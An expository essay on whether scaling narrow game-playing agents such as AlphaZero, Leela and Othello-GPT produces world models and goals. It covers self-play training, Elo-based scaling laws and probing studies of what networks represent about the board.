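# Whether scaling narrow game-playing agents yields world models and goals that generalise beyond training

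## How game-playing programs learn, and what counts as a world model or a goal

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), experts at the time had expected this to take at least ten more years. AlphaGo had trained on human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without them. It used self-play, generating its own training data by playing against itself. KataGo, an open-source Go program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, use much the same method.

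These programs are narrow agents. Each trains on a single game, takes only positions from that game as input and outputs only moves. They improve with larger networks, more training games and more computation, regularly enough that researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to the improvement. Would a chess or Go program a million times larger only play better, or would it also come to understand and want things outside the game? The answer depends largely on what "understand" and "want" mean for such a program, which is hard to settle without knowing what the program computes and how training changes it.

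### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero joins a neural network to a search program, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how each improves the other. The network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, written together as θ:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Given a position s, the network returns a policy p, which assigns a probability to each move, and a value estimate v, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the final result for the player to move. Training runs in a loop.

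1. The current position goes into the network, which returns p and v.
2. A tree search explores continuations, 800 of them for each move during training. At every fork it favours moves that it has tried rarely, that the policy rates as likely, and that have so far led to positions with high value estimates. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
3. The program counts how often the search tried each move from the current position. Those counts, turned into proportions, make a new probability distribution, π, and the program draws its move from π.
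4. The same network plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
5. Gradient descent adjusts θ so that, for positions from these games, p moves towards π and v moves towards z. The updated network plays the next games.

The loop works because π is usually a better guide than p. It comes from the same network, but after a look at what the moves lead to. So the network learns to imitate itself-plus-search, and the next search starts from a better place. The quantity that gradient descent reduces, the loss, is

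l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. The middle term, −πᵀ log p, multiplies each entry of π by the logarithm of the matching entry of p, adds up the products, and negates the sum. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term, c‖θ‖², is the weight penalty, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the constant c sets how strongly training discourages large ones.

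In an invented position, White has three legal moves: a quiet rook move, a knight sacrifice and a pawn push. The network returns p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.1, so the rook move has the highest probability and White's estimated chances are slightly better than even. The early simulations mostly follow the policy and try the rook move. But positions a few moves beyond the sacrifice get high value estimates, so the later simulations mostly try the sacrifice. The final visit counts are 160, 600 and 40, which gives π = (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). White sacrifices the knight and wins forty moves later, so z = +1.

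The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term, with natural logarithms, is −(0.20 log 0.5 + 0.75 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.2), or about 1.12. Without the weight penalty, the loss is 1.93. Suppose gradient descent shifts the outputs to p = (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) and v = 0.25. The loss falls to 1.44, and the sacrifice now has the highest probability before any search begins. (A real training step averages over 4,096 positions and shifts the outputs for each one far less.) If White had gone on to lose, the policy would have received the same push towards the sacrifice, because that push comes from the search, not the result. Only the value update would have differed, lowering the estimate instead of raising it. Over many similar positions, the squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, which is 0.4 for six wins, two draws and two losses.

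This procedure uses the rules of the game to check for a win, both when a game finishes and when a simulated line of play reaches the end during the search. Nothing in the procedure refers to anything off the board. The chess network's input is an 8 × 8 × 119 block of numbers that encodes the last eight positions, castling rights and a few counters. Its output covers 4,672 conceivable moves.

Silver and colleagues trained their chess program for 700,000 steps, which took nine hours and 44 million games. The finished program played 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion engine, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar run, in which the self-play program switched to a newer copy of the network every 1,000 steps.

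### Programs that learn in other ways

Stockfish relies much more on search. Its alpha-beta search works through the tree of moves and replies, skipping branches that cannot change the choice of move and others that seem unpromising by rules of thumb. The version that lost to AlphaZero scored positions by hand-written features such as material, mobility and king safety. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes little computation to run because a typical move changes only part of its calculation. Version 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers used a strong Leela network to score hundreds of billions of training positions, so the evaluation in the leading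 conventional engine now comes indirectly from self-play.

Other networks learn by imitation and play without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict those 15 billion estimates. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. A network can also imitate recorded games by learning to predict the next move from only the list of moves so far.

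Other agents learn from reward alone. In 2013 DeepMind trained a network to play Atari video games from screen pixels, with the score as reward and no search through future moves. Plaat's textbook treats this line of work as separate from the chess tradition. DeepMind combined it with tree search a few years later in AlphaGo.

These programs differ a good deal in how much of the game their makers hand to them.

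| Kind of program | What the network learns from | Search during play | Rules of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, KataGo, Leela | Its own games | Yes | Supplied |
| Stockfish | Evaluations from other engines | Yes, very fast | Supplied |
| Imitator of engine evaluations | Stockfish's estimates | No | List of legal moves supplied |
| Imitator of game records | Lists of moves | No | Learned from the records, as far as needed |
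| Atari agent | Pixels and score | No | Learned from play, as far as needed |

AlphaZero has perfect knowledge of the game's rules, according to Silver and colleagues, despite its reputation for starting from nothing. Its search uses the rules to work out what position follows each move, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. DeepMind's later MuZero had to learn a substitute for those rules.

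### Measuring strength

Most comparisons between these programs use Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected score. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the usual formula for A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 2600 should average 0.76 points per game against one rated 2400. Over 100 games that could mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The table that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses for human players also gives 0.76, though it is based on a slightly different curve and differs a little from the formula at larger rating gaps. To update the rating of a player as strong as the favourite here, FIDE multiplies the difference between actual and expected score by 10, so the favourite gains 2.4 rating points for a win and loses 7.6 for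 a defeat.

A rating is meaningful only within the pool of opponents it was measured against. On Lichess, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs.

Their tournament also shows how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from outside its network. AlphaZero was rated 1777 when it played directly from its policy and 2470 when it ran 400 search simulations per move. With a gap that large, the stronger side should score about 98 per cent. So a remark like "AlphaZero understands chess" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the network alone or to the network with its search and its copy of the rules.

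### What "world model" can mean

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things researchers call world models. For game-playing programs, it helps to distinguish between a supplied simulator, a learned predictor and a readable representation.

AlphaZero searches ahead using a simulator that programmers wrote to specify what each move does. The simulator is a perfect model of chess, but AlphaZero did not learn it, so it is not evidence about learning.

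A learned predictor does the same job with weights instead of hand-written rules. The survey *World Models* (2026) takes the core meaning of "world model" in current machine learning to be a model of how the environment changes and how that change depends on the agent's actions. Such a model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and action a.

Most of the disputes are about the readable representation, a subtler kind of world model that training may have produced without anyone building it into the network. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's internal activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set conditions that rule out trivial cases. An equally simple probe must fail on the raw input, because a network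 that only carries the fact along from its input has learned nothing. It must also fail on the output, because otherwise the task itself forced the network to represent the fact. Finally, changing the representation should change what the network does.

AlphaZero's chess network fails the input condition for the most obvious facts. A probe could easily find where the white queen stands, because the input already contains her position. A network that reads only a list of moves is a much more interesting case, since it would have to work out the queen's square. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes of AlphaZero measure correlation, not causation, so the probes don't show whether a fact affects the network's output. Showing that requires editing the activations. Li and colleagues give an example from outside games, a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews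 and had one neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron at different values.

A representation that passes every test may still fall short of a learned predictor. Li and colleagues' definition covers only whether the network encodes the present state, not the effects of actions. Under the stricter definition, a world model must let a system predict how its environment responds to actions, so encoding the board is only half of what is required.

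Strong play alone does not show whether a program has a world model. A lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but few people would call that a model of the game. However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which comes close enough to optimal on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from its policy. The theorem does not apply to AlphaZero, which has only one goal. Whichever definition of a world model one uses, the only worlds considered so far are board games.

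### What "goal" can mean

The word "goal" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who says that AlphaZero's goal is to win may be referring to its training reward, something inside it, or its behaviour.

The training reward is the −1, 0 or +1 at the end of the game. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call it the base objective and point out that once training ends, a network's actions no longer depend on it. The reward affects later play only through the weights it shaped during training. Whether the trained agent pursues reward is a separate question. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that reinforcement learning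 does not produce one by default. Turner limits the argument to methods that train a policy directly from reward, without a model or search. AlphaZero uses search in training, so the argument does not straightforwardly apply to it.

An internal target is a representation of some outcome that the system uses to choose its actions. Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower term, mesa-objective, for the target of a system that runs its own internal search. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an example of an internal target in a network trained with rewards to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The researchers found 11 internal channels that seemed to track where the cheese was, and they could send the agent to other squares by editing them. A score for how readily the agent headed for the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695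 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so part of the mechanism remained unidentified.

Whether AlphaZero has a goal depends on which part of it one means. Programmers wrote the search to select positions with high value estimates, so the complete program has an explicit target by design. The network alone may have no such target.

In the loosest, behaviourist sense, a system wants an outcome if it reliably brings that outcome about despite varied obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. Stockfish wants to win at chess in this sense, because it finds a way to win against almost any defence. Without the condition about obstacles, the definition would also cover simple objects. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and that one could describe it as pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this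 description explains nothing.

An agent's behaviour also doesn't settle which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how an observer could tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin, and conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. That conclusion seems stronger than their examples support, because two goals that fit the same record can still lead to different behaviour in a new situation, which an experimenter can observe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may pursue a target and still miss it because its map is wrong, and so judges the agent's moves against the map decoded from its activations.

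Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads expertly for the red objects, its skill at mazes has carried over but the intended goal has not.

### How far from training

That maze is still very close to the training mazes, but "generalisation" also covers situations much further from training. Four distances from training are worth distinguishing, and at each one a program's skill can generalise differently from its goal.

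The shortest step beyond training is to a new position under the same rules. Every serious program has to handle this, because games reach unfamiliar positions within a few moves. In the test games that Ruoss and colleagues used, only 14.7 per cent of positions also appeared in the largest training set, and most of those came from the opening.

The next kind of change is to the rules, such as chess without castling or Go with a different scoring rule. A programmer can quickly give AlphaZero's search the new rules, but the network's policy and value estimates still reflect the old ones until it trains again. Fischer Random chess is a borderline case. It shuffles the pieces on the back rank and changes little else, so it could also count as a case of new positions.

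AlphaZero's networks generalise less across games than its record suggests. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm successfully for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate network for each game. The chess network cannot accept a Go position, since the boards differ in size and the inputs encode different things. The training method carried over, but each network had to learn its game from scratch.

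Finally, there is the question of generalising beyond games. In 2018 Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* collected researchers' doubts about this. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot learning at Berkeley, observed that all the successes had come in settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. The article added that winning is an unusually clear objective, and that a self-driving car has no equivalent. These doubts concern skill and the methods available in 2018. The question about goals is odder, because a chess network's outputs mean nothing off the board. Someone would first have to connect it to a robot arm or a computer account, and it is far from clear what, if anything, it would then pursue.

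## How playing strength grows with model size, data and compute

Researchers routinely make chess networks larger, and the effect on play is regular enough to fit with a formula. The clearest measurements come from small games, where researchers have enough compute to train hundreds of agents and can compare them with perfect play.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles on a board whose quarters rotate. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and at most 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros used networks with between 4 and 256 units in each hidden layer, and they repeated every training run six times with different random seeds.

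### From a power law to a straight line

In both games, playing strength rose as a power of the number of parameters, the network's adjustable weights. "Strength" has an exact meaning here. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of contests, gives each player a positive number γ, and player A's expected score against player B is

E = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

A player three times as strong as the opponent therefore averages 0.75 points per game. An Elo rating R is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 log₁₀ γ. Now suppose that strength is a power of the number of parameters N, with constants k and α:

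γ = k N^α

Taking logarithms and multiplying by 400 gives

R = 400 α log₁₀ N + 400 log₁₀ k

The last term is the same for every agent, so it cancels out of any difference between two ratings. Plotting rating against the logarithm of N gives a straight line with a slope of 400α.

Neumann and Gros measured the exponent α as 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Each tenfold increase in the size of a Connect Four network should therefore add 400 × 0.88 = 352 Elo points. The larger network should average 0.88 points per game against the smaller one, which matches the exponent only by coincidence.

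The line flattened only when the Connect Four agents came within about 10 points of a perfect solver. By contrast, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess engines might keep improving over many further orders of magnitude of computation, although they can already beat any human. Neumann and Gros also rated the Connect Four agents using only their games against the solver and deliberately weakened versions of it. They got almost the same exponent, which suggests that the original result doesn't just reflect habits shared by similar agents playing each other.

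These exponents apply when training runs long enough that it no longer limits the agent. When compute (the total calculations in training) is the limit, the exponent is 0.55 in both games, so ten times the compute adds about 220 points. Combining the two laws shows that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes to longer training. By that standard, AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them, though Neumann and Gros caution that chess and Go may follow a different trend.

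Larger networks also had consistently higher ratings than smaller ones after training on the same number of self-play positions. But they still need more positions in total to make the best use of a compute budget.

### Small boards, large boards and search

The formula for playing strength can also include the game's difficulty. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board is easy to resize. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against each other.

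As compute increased, the best rating on every board stayed flat near random play, then rose steadily by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, then levelled off at perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7, so a 9 × 9 board takes about 2,400 times as much as a 5 × 5 board. A curve fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

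Playing strength grows more than twice as steeply as in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied depth as well as width. The evidence that growth follows a power law seems stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

Jones also varied how much the agents searched when they played. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, since search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's moves in every position. But search has to be repeated at every move.

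In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network of 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days, then tested it against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The weights are identical in every row. The first hundred searches add about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase adds 137.

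### What the extra capacity goes on

Increasing a network's size doesn't improve its play evenly across the game. Neumann and Gros used a perfect solver to check their Connect Four agents' value estimates on positions from random play. The error barely changed with network size, even though the agents' ratings differed by hundreds of points. The larger networks must therefore have improved at something other than evaluating these positions.

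Neumann and Gros (2024) report in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that larger agents had lower error, measured against a solver, on the positions that agents reach in their own games. Some of these positions are much more common than others. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, which is best known from word frequencies. The n-th most common position appears in proportion to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the hundredth most common position appears a hundredth as often as the most common one.

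The game's branching alone can produce this pattern. In a game with two possible moves at every turn and players who choose at random, each of the 2 positions after one move appears in half of all games, each of the 4 positions after two moves in a quarter, and each of the 1,024 positions after ten moves in about one game in a thousand. Frequency falls roughly as fast as the number of positions grows. Real rules and skilled play smooth these steps into a line.

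Training reduces the error on common positions first. This resembles an explanation of language-model scaling laws that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which a network learns separate pieces of a task in order of frequency, and a larger network has room for more of them. In Connect Four, however, the error rises smoothly with rarity instead of jumping at a cut-off, probably because positions resemble one another and a network can apply what it learns from one to the next. The order also runs from harder positions to easier ones, the reverse of what one might expect. Common positions come early in the game, with the most play still ahead, and a conventional solver takes far longer to work them out than rare, late ones.

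To test whether the frequencies matter, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained agents picked their moves. This changed both the frequency curve and the scaling exponent, even in a range where the agents chose good moves as often as before. The experiment supports a link between the curve and the exponent, but nobody has yet derived the Elo law from Zipf's law.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 5, 23 and 79 million parameters to predict human players' chess moves. Increasing model size improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. They suggest that weak players' moves are simple but erratic, so a better model has little left to learn about them, while strong players are more consistent and harder to understand.

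### When a larger network plays worse

In checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The smaller Oware agents were not playing perfectly, since agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros propose a mechanism for this pattern.

1. Both games remove pieces from the board, so very different games end in the same few, nearly empty positions. Oware has only 1,728 arrangements of three seeds. Many endgame positions are therefore among the most common of all. The hundred most common Oware positions are all openings, but soon after that endgames make up more than 80 per cent.
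2. Training fits common positions first. A small network runs out of capacity soon after the openings, while a large one goes on to fit a great many endgames.
3. As the agents improve, the correct value of an opening position changes. An opening that leads to a draw between random players may be a win for one side between strong ones. Endgame values hardly move, because the result is already settled.
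4. These shifting targets leave some of the network's units permanently inactive, which reduces its capacity.
5. The small network has fitted little except openings, so further training mostly relearns them. The large network already has low error on its many endgames. Relearning the openings would mean giving up some of that accuracy, and training can get stuck.
6. The large agent ends up accurate in endgames, where search would usually find the right move anyway, and poor in openings, where it needs the network most.

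The evidence is strongest for the first and last parts of this chain. Endgames are as common as step 1 requires, and larger Oware networks had lower error on late positions and higher error on early ones. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose again during training, while the error on late positions kept falling. Steps 3 to 5 are a hypothesis about why this happens, but removing all late positions from the training data did not fix the problem in Oware, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros attributed the problem to Oware's input format, which uses whole numbers where the other games use zeros and ones.

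Inactive units may also cause problems outside board games. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simply enlarging networks that learn from screen pixels made them perform worse, and traced much of the decline to the connection between the image-processing layers and the rest of the network. Whatever the exact cause in Oware, training uses extra capacity to reduce the loss on the training data, which usually also leads to more wins.

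### Do new kinds of behaviour appear at particular sizes?

Before his experiments, Jones wondered whether performance would show spikes, which might mean that a network had learned a key insight. He found none, but said that Hex might be a special case because its rules are simple.

Recent chess results don't reveal any thresholds either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compared networks of 6 million and 240 million parameters. Playing without search, the larger network had a rating of 2347 and solved 93.5 per cent of a set of puzzles, compared with 2105 and 65.3 per cent for the smaller. It also recognised a fortress, a defensive set-up that a stronger side cannot break, in a position that Stockfish scored as clearly winning after examining 11 billion positions. But the comparison covers only two sizes, trained on different amounts of data, so it cannot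 show whether such abilities arrive gradually or all at once.

Their later Chessformer work increased playing strength by changing the network's design while holding its size almost constant. The network takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts how it relates them according to the position, so it can treat distant squares on a bishop's diagonal as close. The Leela engine played over 100 Elo points stronger with a Chessformer network of 191 million parameters than with an older network of 195 million. In a more controlled comparison, Monroe and colleagues found that a network of 2.5 million parameters with the new design roughly matched one of 3.7 million with a standard way of encoding position. The paper does not report a depth at which a new style of play emerges.

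The best evidence for thresholds comes from simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach commanded locations without demonstrations or hand-designed rewards. Most networks in this field have 2 to 5 layers, and theirs had up to 1,024. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze and 64 for a humanoid that had to get round a wall. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the walled maze, the 64-layer agent still struggled and fell, while one with 256 layers learned to vault the wall.

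Depth also changed what the networks learned about a maze. The 4-layer network rated locations by their straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall was in the way, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the route around it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on journeys of up to 3 units and then tested them on longer ones. The 4-layer agents reached only the easiest new goal, 4 units away. The 64-layer agents sometimes reached the farthest, which shows that they could generalise within the same maze by combining short journeys into one they had never made in training.

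Deeper networks gave little or no benefit with most of the other learning algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, or when the agent learned mainly from a fixed set of recordings. Even with their own algorithm, a deep network trained only on a shallow agent's experience did about as badly as a shallow network. Depth helped only when the agent also explored enough to collect useful data.

Some of the sharpness may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted how many time steps an agent spent near its goal, so an agent that nearly reaches it scores no better than one that falls over at the start. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that average score was also a poor guide to the results of larger runs in two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They instead had agents compete on identical levels, counted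 the higher score as a win, and computed Elo ratings. The ratings rose steadily, by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, and allowed predictions for runs up to a hundred times larger. However, the best network size in Craftax did not always grow with the compute budget, and Zheng and colleagues argue that one should not expect a scaling law in every environment. The humanoid's vault is a new behaviour under any scoring method, and a smooth Elo curve could conceal such changes because it averages over thousands of different situations.

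### What a rating cannot show

Elo ratings depend only on results, so an agent can gain 300 points from a larger network, a better design or more search. Braun's network represents the same things about chess at an Elo rating of 1,658 as at 3,251, because only the search changed.

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. He treats the similarity as a possible coincidence, but it shows that a process with very little structure can produce a smooth scaling curve.

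If the Connect Four exponent held indefinitely and perfect play did not limit playing strength, a network a million times larger would gain about 2,100 Elo points and concede roughly one point in every 190,000 games to the original. The formula gives the same result whether the larger network has learned general principles of the game or fitted an enormous number of separate positions, so researchers have to look at its activations to tell which it has done.

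## What the network represents about the game

A network produces thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers, called activations, for each position it processes. The clearest evidence of what they represent comes from Othello, where two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

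### Probing and intervention

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board inside it.

1. Give the network the opening moves of a game and record the activations at one layer, a list of 512 numbers written x.
2. Use an ordinary program to work out the true board, and label each tile black, white or empty.
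3. Do this for many positions, and train a probe to predict a tile's label from x.
4. Measure the probe's error on positions that it did not train on.
5. Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, for comparison.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wx), taking a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three labels and turning the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units between the activations and the output, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

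A low probe error does not prove that the network uses the information. A powerful probe might compute much of the label itself. The probe might also be detecting something that only correlates with the label. For example, a probe for king safety might be measuring how many pieces are left on the board.

An intervention tests for use by changing the activations.

1. Choose a position and a tile to change, for example by turning a white disc on E6 black. Call the altered board B′.
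2. Run the network up to a chosen layer and adjust x until the probe reports B′. Each adjustment is x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where p(x) is the probe's prediction, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, but it changes the activations and leaves all the weights alone.
3. Let the network compute the next layer, then edit again, and continue to the last layer. Repeated edits are necessary because later layers also draw on the earlier moves, which still imply a white disc and partly restore it.
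4. Compare the network's predicted moves with the moves that are legal on B′.

If the network's predictions change to match the altered board, the network uses the representation the probe found. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have produced activations unlike any that occur naturally.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in a game, without giving it the board or the rules. Its input was a sequence of moves, each represented by a symbol for one of the 60 playable tiles, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time after training on championship games and 0.01 per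 cent after training on synthetic games, compared with 93.29 per cent before any training.

A test for memorisation removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible first moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had errors above 20 per cent at every layer. Nonlinear probes had an error of 1.7 per cent at the best layer of the network trained on synthetic games and 9.4 per cent for the one trained on championship games, compared with about 26 per cent for a network with random weights.

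Li and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board in 1,000 positions from legal play. They judged its top predictions against the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missing as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never occur in legal play, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network couldn't have memorised what to do on those boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its representation of the board.

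The training data also affected which tiles influenced the predicted move. Li and colleagues tested this by changing tiles one at a time. In the network trained on synthetic games, almost no tiles had much effect except those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good moves.

Linear probes had failed only because they were trained to label discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. Suppose one weighted sum of activations is +1 when the disc on D3 belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. No linear probe can recover "black" from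 this number, because it would have to reverse the sign on every other move. With the new labels, linear probes worked, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by adding vectors to its activations. They also found that the network linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped.

Othello-GPT's input does not contain the board, so it meets the condition that AlphaZero's chess network fails. It must also apply the effects of each move to keep its representation of the board up to date, which is part of what a learned predictor does.

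Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models of different designs. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. They also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and report high similarity between models and up to 99 per cent accuracy at identifying board positions without labelled examples. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one architecture or one kind of probe, though this comparison does not test whether the models use it.

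Predicting two moves at once was much harder than predicting one. The rate of illegal predictions rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. If the second move had been as easy to predict as the first, the rate would have been at most about 0.2 per cent. Pretraining on ordinary language usually made the models worse at Othello.

### Chess from game records

Othello has one kind of piece and random games are easy to generate, so the result might not have extended to harder games or human play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against Stockfish 16 at its weakest setting, rated around 1300 Elo. In a sample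 of 100 games, each had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

A linear probe identified which of 13 possible states a square was in with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. It also made some neighbouring pieces less distinct, which may account for some of the remaining illegal moves.

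The networks also represented the strength of the players. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with about 90 per cent accuracy, although the game text did not include ratings. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network won only 16.7 per cent of them, but adding a "high skill" vector to its activations raised this to 43.2 per cent. One explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the network predicted more weak moves. Because it was trained to predict human moves rather than to win, it played worse than it could have.

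### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero gets the board as input, so the interesting question is what it works out from it. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position, such as the difference in material or the mobility of the pieces. They took some from Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 more. They then trained linear probes at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many points during a million training steps. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

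r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Many concepts became easier to detect in the network from about 32,000 training steps, when its choice of moves was also changing quickly. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score for the first 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps, probes beyond the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75. The network's value estimates depended mainly on material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run produced very similar results.

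Probe accuracy also changes from layer to layer. Probes for checks, threats and possible queen captures improved steadily through the early layers. This is partly because each step combines information only from adjacent squares, so the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's diagonal across the board. Probes for a threatened checkmate kept improving up to the last layers, an early sign of computation about future moves. But probes for threats in general and for material imbalance did best at an early layer and then got much worse. Later layers may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

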